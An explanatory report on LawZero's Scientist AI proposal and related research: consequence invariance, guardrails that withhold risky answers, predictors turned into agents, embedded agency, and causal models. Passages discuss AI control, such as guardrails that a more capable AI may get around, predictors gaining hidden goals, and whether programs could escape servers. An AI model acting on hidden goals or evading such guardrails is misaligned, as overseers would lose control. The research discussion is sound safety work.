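The first step in LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is to change the training data. People write to persuade and entertain as well as to inform, so a model that learns to continue their text learns how they pursue their aims, along with their mistakes. LawZero proposes to turn each statement into a record of who said it, where and when, a process it calls contextualization. For example, the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become a record that Ptolemy wrote it, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program results and proven statements would be included as plain facts.

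*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that whenever a record says somebody made a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why they made it. Suppose a supplier's website says that toilet paper is in stock. The site says this 90% of the time when it's true and 30% when it's false, and before looking we put the chance that it's true at 50%. The chance is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If a second, equally reliable site checked independently and said the same, the chance would rise to 90%. If the second site merely copied the first, the chance would stay at 75%.

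Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to make the same claim, growing more confident with every copy. A system trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim.

The next component is the predictor, written Q. It receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability that y is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they concern which words come next. The predictor's target is:

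P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

P₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours simpler explanations, and D_n is the dataset of n records. P_n is the posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the prior and the data. No computer could calculate it exactly, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. Once the prior and the data are fixed, each question has one correct answer, so an answer cannot be chosen for its effect.

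A separate generator proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the predictor to assess. For example, a mathematical conjecture may look doubtful until the generator offers a proof sketch, whose steps the predictor can then check. The system can use a biased or even misleading generator, because the generator's suggestions count only to the extent that the predictor judges them probable.

### Training without regard to consequences

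Neither the untrained network, which consists of random numbers, nor the posterior has coherent goals. The danger is that training produces a network somewhere between the two that does have goals. LawZero's main safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may depend on how the predictor's answers affect the world. This rules out both rewarding answers that please users and keeping whichever version of the network led to better results after release.

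The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but only as more facts to predict correctly. To keep it from benefiting from self-fulfilling predictions, its trainers ask what would happen if it gave a particular answer, regardless of the answer it would actually give. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure that it answers such questions accurately.

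Bengio and colleagues also give consequence invariance a mathematical form. Take any way of swapping possible futures, written σ, that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers follow the swap:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

They illustrate this with a position on a number line that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, provided that this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that announces 0.7 at −3 must announce 0.3 at +3, and 0.5 at 0. The predictor can't steer the position towards +5 from everywhere on the line, because it would have to announce more than 0.5 at −3, 0 and +3.

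But announcing 0.7 at −3 and 0.3 at +3 does steer towards 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't protect against a target, such as 0, that is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry of the training process, not of every half-trained network, where random errors would break it. They concede that this would be hard to verify from the network's behaviour.

### Code that acts and a guardrail that refuses

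The predictor only returns probabilities. A scaffold does everything else, such as searching for documents, using tools and deciding whether to release an answer. Before it releases one, it uses the predictor as a guardrail. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the scaffold compares the probability of H with and without the answer:

increase in risk = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | release nothing)

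Here logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which a change from 1% to 2% is much larger than one from 50% to 51%. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance of harm if the user sees that figure. Suppose the chance of harm would be 1% if the user saw nothing. Showing the figure would then raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. If the threshold were, say, 0.5, the user would get no answer.

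Withholding the answer is an action in the sense used in this report, because the scaffold selects it for its expected effect. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any goals to be in code that people can read and audit, not in the network's weights.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument concerns harms that one wrong answer is unlikely to cause. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot with the predictor as its guardrail. The chatbot could severely harm many initially healthy users only if the guardrail approved a long series of bad replies. Suppose there are 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors would wrongly approve any given one. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that approved all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

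Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. That assumption would often be wrong, because one basic error about depression might lead a network to make thousands of these mistakes together.

Even if dangerous networks are rare, that isn't enough to show that training won't find them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them because the score improves as a network gets closer to being one. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the score doesn't also improve as a network gets closer to being dangerous. Consequence invariance is supposed to provide that reason, because a training process that never registers the effects of answers can't reward a network for getting closer to causing harm.

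The theorem combines these two points. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of H above a limit that the designers set. It then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training:

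P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Training multiplies the dangerous share of predictors in each band by at most C_bad, and that share starts at no more than R_shell, so the average over the bands can't exceed C_bad times R_shell. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

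So the safety case depends on how small the two numbers are, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show that R_shell is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. R_shell could be large if mistakes about harm barely affect the loss, because many of the otherwise accurate predictors in a band could then make those mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to include a meaningful share of questions about harm.

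Another worry is that a network might develop a hidden process with a goal of its own, even though nothing in training rewarded it. Proponents of this view reply that wrong answers, whatever their source, would have to form the same rare pattern to cause harm. They also rely on the written explanations, where an agent's reasoning should show up, but concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear there.

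### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes that don't form a pattern, inputs designed to fool the system, several predictors interacting, and agents built on top of a predictor. They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data to steer what happens after deployment.

A less obvious limit is that the theorem's test for danger depends on the posterior, not on the real world. If the dataset contains nothing about some hazard, even a perfect reasoner working from it would miss the hazard, and the answers would still count as safe under the theorem.

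The guardrail also checks one answer at a time. Suppose 100 answers each add 0.05 to the risk of harm on the logit scale. Each increase is far below a threshold of 0.5, but together they raise the risk from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that the total stays within the designers' limit, unless someone checks it for each use. They also assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which may be false when hospital staff are waiting for an answer.

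### What LawZero has built so far

Much of the design is still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They haven't tested whether a predictor trained this way would match the abilities of a language model, or shown exactly how the rule against rewarding consequences relates to its mathematical form. They propose experiments to test several of their assumptions.

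Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the core components (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's November 2026 article, researchers were still building the system.

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a more modest immediate goal, a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. The 2025 plan was to make such a guardrail by training an existing model further. The safety argument for the full design wouldn't apply to a guardrail made this way, because that argument assumes training starts from a random network, and an existing model has already learned to imitate people.

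### Competition from agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will outcompete tools. One reason is that a program that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and loses to one that doesn't, most clearly in fields such as share trading. The other is that agents learn and reason better because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which problems to spend time on. Even a company that only wanted good answers would then have a reason to build an agent. Companies have since moved in that direction with coding agents such as Codex.

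Bengio and colleagues reply to the general objection, without mentioning Gwern, that the whole system can be active as long as the predictor isn't. The scaffold may search, query databases and run code to improve the answer to the current question. If a trained component chooses the tools, it should be judged by whether the prediction improves, not by its effect on the world. But they rule out training the predictor on the results of its own interactions, since that would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove. The reply deals fairly well with speed but gives up part of the advantage in learning.

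LawZero could accept that agents will win most of the market and sell guardrails for them. But Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find a way around it. If Gwern is right that acting makes a system smarter, a guardrail that never acts will tend to fall behind the agents it guards.

### Learning by acting

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, take the point about learning further in *Agency in Humans and AI*, where they call action "a primary way of learning". Every action is also an experiment, because whoever acts expects some result and learns that the expectation was wrong if the result is different. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they took human input away. Chai and Railton also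 think that intelligence and agency evolved together in animals. If they are right, LawZero can't keep raising intelligence indefinitely while keeping goal-directedness low.

One answer is that learning requires somebody to act, but not necessarily the learner. A doctor who has never run a drug trial can learn from the published results. LawZero's dataset can include records of other people's experiments, and the data for a later training run can include the consequences of the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a predictor could help design experiments for people to carry out. Chai and Railton themselves mention AlphaFold, which identifies protein structures, as a system that people don't usually count as an agent. Its success suggests that a system can learn a great deal about one field from other people's measurements.

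Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of relying on other people's actions. Suppose two theories fit all past observations equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%. Scientist AI would answer 50% and investigate no further, because it has no drive to find out which theory is right. An agent that wanted to know would run the trial. Scientist AI learns only as fast as others act and record what happened, whereas AlphaZero could play millions of games without waiting for anyone.

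Letting a predictor practise in a simulation would protect the world during training, but it wouldn't stop the predictor from developing preferences. AlphaZero's games had no effects outside the computer, yet it learned from wins and losses and came to choose moves that win.

### A predictor inside an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user might do this, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. The user doesn't even need to mention an agent. A short program can go through the possible actions a and pick the one with the highest value of:

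Q(goal | do(a))

The household could ask the predictor how likely they are to get through the month without running out of toilet paper if they order 0, 12 or 24 rolls. If the answers are 0.40, 0.97 and 0.99, the program orders 24. When the supplier switches to packs of six and somebody tells the predictor, the probabilities change and the program orders 4 packs. By the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, the predictor and the program together are an agent, although the predictor still has no preference about toilet paper.

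Bengio and colleagues agree, and say that their guarantees don't rule out such uses. The goal in this arrangement is at least written in the program, so the household can find it easily and change it by editing one line. A goal that a network learned in training is harder to find and change.

The safety argument doesn't extend to the combination, though. It treats scattered mistakes as fairly harmless because they rarely line up, but a program that searches for the highest probability will favor mistakes that raise it. If the predictor badly overrates one plan in 1,000, a person who asks about a few will probably never notice. A program that compares 10,000 plans will encounter about ten overrated ones, and may well choose one of them because its score is too high.

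LawZero plans to restrict what users can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and refusing questions about how agents would behave. Under these rules, the system could still answer the question about toilet paper, and similar questions about a power grid or an election, unless the guardrail judged the answers harmful. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions of the predictor among LawZero's current research directions. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that technical measures alone wouldn't be enough to deal with people who would build agents without such precautions, and called for legislation and international treaties.

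## The view that every computer is already part of the world

LawZero's designers try to stop a predictor from choosing its answers for their effects. Like the other views so far, their plan depends on a boundary between the system and the world, with text going in and probabilities coming out. Researchers who study embedded agency point out that this boundary has no basis in physics. A server is a physical object made of silicon and copper that draws current, gives off heat and can be ruined by a flood. These researchers ask how a system inside the world could choose actions in that world, or even model it.

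### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two imaginary characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He is clever enough to model the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can physically affect him, so he never has to think about himself.

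Demski and Garrabrant describe Emmy as part of the world she is trying to change and made of the same material. Her choices are events in that world rather than inputs from a game controller outside it. Her memory is much smaller than the world, and she can damage or improve the machinery she thinks with.

From the user's side, the household's ordering system resembles Alexei, who watches a screen and presses buttons. It receives a price and a stock count and returns a number. A technician sees the same system as a box on a shelf under a pipe. If the pipe leaks, the water may change the next order, even though nobody listed water among the system's inputs.

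### An ideal agent outside the world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave Alexei's position a mathematical form in 2000 with AIXI, an ideal agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. At step k it chooses its action by this rule:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum in the formula is over computer programs q that might be the environment. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations o and rewards r, and the sum includes only programs that would produce the observations and rewards in question. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI uses these weights to calculate the expected total reward through the final step m, and picks the action for which it is highest.

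AIXI's actions always enter the program q from outside, and no program on the list describes what computes them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI treats its own rule for choosing actions as fixed, whatever happens in the environment.

Suppose AIXI managed the household's orders and one of its options would overheat its own processor. Its formula takes the maximum at every later step, so it calculates the option's value as if AIXI would keep choosing perfectly afterwards. Some versions can roughly represent a shutdown by letting the stream of observations end, but they can't represent damage that leaves the machine running and changes how it chooses. AIXI could learn to avoid heat if its rewards had fallen every time the room got warm, but that wouldn't help with damage that comes without warning.

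AIXI also has no exact hypothesis about a world containing another AIXI, because its list includes only environments that a computer could run, and no computer could finish AIXI's calculation. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI assumes away the difficulties that Emmy faces. They don't object to the idealisation itself, since a theory can explain something useful without being practical to run.

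They divide those difficulties into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** how a system can compare actions when its own choice is one more fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how a system can model a world that is larger than itself and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how a system can build a more capable successor, or become one, and be sure that the successor will pursue the original goals.
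- **Subsystem alignment:** how a system can keep its own parts from working against it.

Delegation and subsystems matter most for systems that improve themselves or create other agents, but even a program that orders toilet paper raises puzzles about how it should choose actions and model the world.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it cares about is money. Alexei would compare the two outcomes and take the ten. An agent that knows its own code may be able to work out in advance what it will do, which makes the alternative hard to think about. If it is certain to take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, and the usual formula for what to expect breaks down:

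P(outcome | take 5) = P(outcome and take 5) / P(take 5) = 0/0

An agent that reasons by logical proof can choose the worse option, taking 5 when it could take 10. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent knows its own program and that of its simple universe, which gives the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent searches for proofs that "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes 10, it gets y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. This procedure seems safe because x should be 5 and y should be 10.

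The trouble comes from one particular sentence, P: "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0." It also takes a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
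2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10. In standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows both programs.
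6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

More thinking doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees what happens.

Several obvious repairs only partly work. If the agent looks for the shortest proofs first, it will quickly prove that choosing 10 pays 10, and choose it. But if someone rewrites the universe's program as a more complicated but equivalent one, the misleading proof may be shorter. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation often fails too, because it can make the same mistake in the 95% of cases it considers likely. If it thinks it would take the other option only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will associate that option with being damaged and avoid it for a bad reason.

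A more promising fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, in a way it can't predict, so that it learns from experience how well each option turns out. But the agent can still learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may fail to foresee a single random theft, or excuse it as an anomaly, but won't hire an applicant who steals routinely. An agent that tried stealing at random would therefore overestimate how well a policy of stealing works.

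Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that we don't understand how anyone, human or machine, reasons about options they won't take. They aren't predicting that real machines will turn down ten dollars. An agent inside the problem can't imagine putting a different agent in its place, as we can from outside.

The short program that queries a predictor about ordering 0, 12 or 24 rolls avoids the problem by calculating Q(goal | do(a)). This calculation treats the order as set from outside and ignores what produced it, which puts the program in Alexei's position. That is harmless as long as nothing else in the world depends on how the program makes its decisions.

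### Copies of the same system

Companies run many copies of one model, so sometimes another part of the world does decide in the same way as a given AI. In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two households use identical ordering systems during a shortage, and each system can buy a normal amount or hoard. If both buy normally, each household gets 3 points, and if both hoard, each gets 1. If only one system hoards, its household gets 5 and the other gets 0.

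Let p be the probability that the other system buys normally, whatever this one does. Buying normally is then worth 3p points on average, and hoarding is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is always more. So each system hoards, and each household gets 1 point. But apart from any randomness in the sampler, identical systems with identical inputs give the same output. Both households then get either 3 points or 1 point, so buying normally looks better. If the systems are only similar, and make the same choice with probability s, buying normally is worth 3s and hoarding is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s. Buying normally is better when s is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

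In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call agents that reason in terms of p "decoupled". They contrast these with embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else, so that an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. They prove that, under certain conditions, embedded agents settle into stable patterns of behaviour, including forms of cooperation that decoupled agents cannot reach.

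People have long disputed whether this is rational. Critics say that one system's restraint doesn't cause the other's, so this household would have been better off hoarding whatever the other did. Defenders reply that households whose systems reason this way end up with 1 point instead of 3. The dispute also affects what counts as an action. If an action is an output selected for its expected effect, then an output selected because it would be good news about someone else is a borderline case. The system is still choosing between outcomes, but one of them isn't an effect of its choice.

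### A world that contains its own model

A computer with 3 bits of memory can be in 8 states. If the world consists of this computer and 2 more bits, it has 32 possible states, so each state of the memory has to stand for 4 states of the world on average. No finite memory can hold a complete description of itself and everything around it, although some infinitely detailed patterns do contain perfect copies of themselves.

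This limit isn't surprising, and people get by with maps that leave out nearly everything. It matters to theorists because the standard account of learning, Bayesian reasoning, begins with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in. Many of its guarantees require the true world to be on the list. Suppose a program considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. If the coin is fair, the odds swing back and forth forever, reaching 32 to 1 for the second hypothesis whenever heads lead by five and 32 to 1 for the first whenever tails do.

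Even when the true world isn't on its list of hypotheses, a Bayesian reasoner predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on the list. If that hypothesis started with a probability of 1/1,024, the reasoner's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the hypothesis's. But a reasoner that predicts well can still make bad decisions, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true world is on its list.

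Emmy may also know which world she is in without knowing everything that follows from it, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can always win. Her model is also part of the world she is modelling. If road builders read a map of their unfinished road and deliberately build the road differently, no map can be accurate. In rock-paper-scissors, players can avoid a similar problem by randomising, because an opponent who knows that you play each move a third of the time can't exploit this. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle extends this idea by answering questions about machines that consult the same oracle, and randomising where a definite answer would contradict itself.

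Others have tried to rebuild the theory of intelligence so that the agent is part of its environment. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares separates the task of inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent from the task of achieving goals in it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) propose the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. In their most extreme model, the agent is some of the bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful, and Demski and Garrabrant object that it still relies on a designer who chooses the agent from outside the environment.

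Many researchers assumed that having AIXI model its own actions wouldn't be enough to repair it. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent but didn't find one. He and Hutter then analysed "joint AIXI", which treats its actions and observations as a single sequence with a single explanation. They considered an environment that repeats each action back, 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI, unlike ordinary AIXI, keeps falling short of certainty that the next observation will match its action. The probability it gives to the whole run of matches shrinks to zero.

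The proof leaves a large gap, because no computer program could generate those sequences and joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter also found that with one small change, rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any non-random environment, whatever the actions. They don't know whether something similar holds for random environments.

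Meulemans and colleagues study worlds with several such agents. If one agent adds a rival's strategy to its list of possibilities, its own best strategy may change. The rival's list then lacks this new strategy, and once the rival adds it, the problem starts again. They prove that there is a prediction method, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that avoids this loop. It can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same method, but no real computer could run it exactly.

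They see a resemblance to current AI agents, in which one network predicts both actions and observations. A language model does assign probabilities to the tokens of its own purchase request in the same way as to the tokens of the supplier's reply. But a model can predict its own output without using that prediction to choose, and the mathematics doesn't show that language models choose this way.

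### Moving the boundary

If physics doesn't draw a line between an agent and its environment, anyone who wants to talk about agents has to draw one. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a way to draw the line explicitly and work out what changes when it moves. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world, a · e, for each option a and state e.

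Suppose the household's system can only answer yes or no when a person asks whether to order paper today. A reader who obeys the system places an order after a yes and not after a no. A reader who ignores it never orders. With the system as the agent and the reader as the environment, the frame is:

| System's answer | Reader obeys | Reader ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Order | No order |
| No | No order | No order |

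Garrabrant (2020), in slides also called *Cartesian Frames*, defined what an agent can do in such a table. For any set S of possible worlds:

- The agent can ensure S if some a in A puts a · e in S for every e in E.
- The agent can prevent S if some a in A keeps a · e out of S for every e in E.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

The system can prevent an order by answering "no", because neither cell in that row contains an order. It can't ensure an order, because a reader may ignore a "yes". So it controls which word appears on the screen, but not whether paper arrives.

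Now count the reader as part of the agent, an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing. The agent's options are now pairs of an answer and a reaction, and the environment has only one state:

| Option of system and reader together | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes, obey | Order |
| Yes, ignore | No order |
| No, obey | No order |
| No, ignore | No order |

The larger agent can ensure an order by choosing the pair "yes, obey" and prevent one by choosing any of the other three pairs, so it controls the result. Because those three pairs have the same outcome, the theory lets us merge them into one option.

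The two tables describe the same physical setup. Defenders of the everyday argument are describing the smaller agent when they say that the system only produced a word. Poole and Mackworth treat an adviser and its human as one agent, so they are describing the larger one. Both descriptions are correct, as one would expect if agency depends on a frame. But crediting the system with what the pair can do would be a mistake, because the reader can still refuse.

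The system can also gain control without moving the line. If the reader will always obey, we can delete the "ignores" column from the first table. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "assuming". The system then controls the order by itself, even though the reader is still outside the line. Like any intermediary, the reader limits what the system can do only if they might ignore it.

The framework handles this last point crudely because it has no probabilities. If a reader obeys 999 times in 1,000, the table still includes the "ignores" column, so under the framework the system can't ensure an order. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work. They also assume that the agent can freely choose among its options. We could write a valid frame for a thermostat with the options "on" and "off", but it wouldn't show whether the thermostat selects one for a reason.

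A system may also change its own boundary. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes an embedded agent whose capacities to observe, act and compute can vary, partly under its own control. For example, the household's system might use its purchasing tool to rent more memory, which would then be part of the system when it chooses the next order.

### The circuit that became a radio

A laboratory experiment shows how a device's real inputs can differ from those its designers intended. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. A computer generated designs that connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. It set up each design in hardware, measured the output, and bred new designs from the best scorers. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Transistors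 rarely start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The metal tracks on the circuit board worked as an aerial, picking up radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the circuits amplified them. Over the 2 milliseconds of each measurement, those signals were steady enough to produce a good score.

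Nobody had given the circuits a radio input. Other evolved circuits also depended unexpectedly on their surroundings. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because it had become part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. A diagram of the ten transistors would have left out things these devices needed to work.

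The experiment counts against the literal claim that computation stays inside the machine. A list of a system's inputs and outputs is an approximation that can omit important connections. For an ordinary server it is usually a very good approximation, because engineers design digital chips so that each signal settles firmly at high or low, which keeps small disturbances from affecting the calculation. Layzell's experiment deliberately dropped such constraints. Training also scores a language model's text or completed tasks, not the voltages in the chip, so it puts no obvious pressure on the model to exploit those voltages.

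The evolved radio is also weak evidence that a program could find its own way out of a server. The circuits received signals from outside, but Bird and Layzell don't report that any circuit used radio to change something in the laboratory. A circuit also didn't need a goal to end up with an aerial, because the search program kept whatever scored well. The system that adapted was the circuit and the search together, like the thermostat and its designer.

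Even a washing machine is in physical contact with the world, and nobody infers from this that it wants clean clothes. Each order that the household's system calculates warms the server slightly, but this effect does not count as an action. To act through the heat, the system would have to vary it, predict the effects, and find something outside the server that responds to the variation. If the cooling system removes the heat whatever its pattern, the heat's capacity as a channel for action is close to zero.

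*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as having a channel through which a system can make a stable difference to what happens. It explicitly denies that an agent must have goals, so showing that a server has such a channel wouldn't show that it has a goal. The paper also assumes the system's interface instead of discovering it, so someone has to decide which of a server's many physical effects count as its outputs before anyone can measure how much agency it has.

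## Whether predicting the world turns into steering it

People act on predictions, so an AI that only makes predictions can still change the world. LawZero wants to build a predictor that never does this on purpose. The plan could fail if learning to predict well enough amounts to learning to act. It could also fail if a predictor scored on accuracy chooses predictions that help bring about futures that are easy to predict.

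### A prize, a frog and two boxes

Predicting and acting require different calculations, even with the same model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

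The model does well as a spectator. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, tells the model where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert, who opened each box half the time, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it treated the expert's, the same formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. The formula would have given the same probability for box 2 if the model had picked that, but the real chance of getting the prize is ½ either way.

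The mistake is to condition on the choice, which means treating it as a fact that carries information about its causes. The expert's choice carries such information because the location of the prize caused it. The model's choice doesn't, so the model should treat it as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of everything that came before unchanged:

P(prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × P(prize in 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2) = ½

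Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, had made the same point using the example of a statistician who simulates data from her model. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence, because they only reflect assumptions already built into the model.

The two calculations agree if the model can see where the prize is, because its choice then adds no information about the location. They nearly agree if other observations reveal the location, such as the frog croaking. If a host waited for the model to choose and then put the prize in that box, the model would be right to be certain the prize was there, because its choice would determine the location.

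Experience doesn't always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model starts by picking machine 3 at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best jumps from 20% to 60% before it sees any result. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability drops only to 33%, still above the original 20%. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, the same failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%. In one simulated run, a model that treated its choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried several machines and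 ended up playing mostly machine 1.

Language models are prone to this error because each token they produce becomes part of the text they continue. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. People who write such a claim have usually looked at the menu, but the chatbot only guessed. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having an expert show what they would have done at each point. A fixed archive of text can't provide this feedback, and in 2021 they called learning to act from such an archive an open problem. Training on whole tasks probably helps, because the results then follow from the model's own choices.

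### What capable agents must have learned

A model can therefore predict an expert perfectly and still misjudge its own actions. Acting well without being able to predict is much harder. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps choosing well when that environment changes in many different ways. A causal model also predicts the results of interventions.

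The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a program bets each day on whether the ground outside is wet. Experimenters turn on a sprinkler on a randomly chosen share m of days and tell the program what m is. If it rains on a share r of days, the ground is wet with probability m + (1 − m)r, and a good program should switch its bet from dry to wet when this probability passes ½. If the program switches at m = 0.375, the experimenters can work out that r is 0.2 without asking the program how often it rains.

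Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems of the type they study, enough changes of this kind let one recover the whole network of causes that matter to the agent's success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which is true of a bet on the weather but not of a purchase order.

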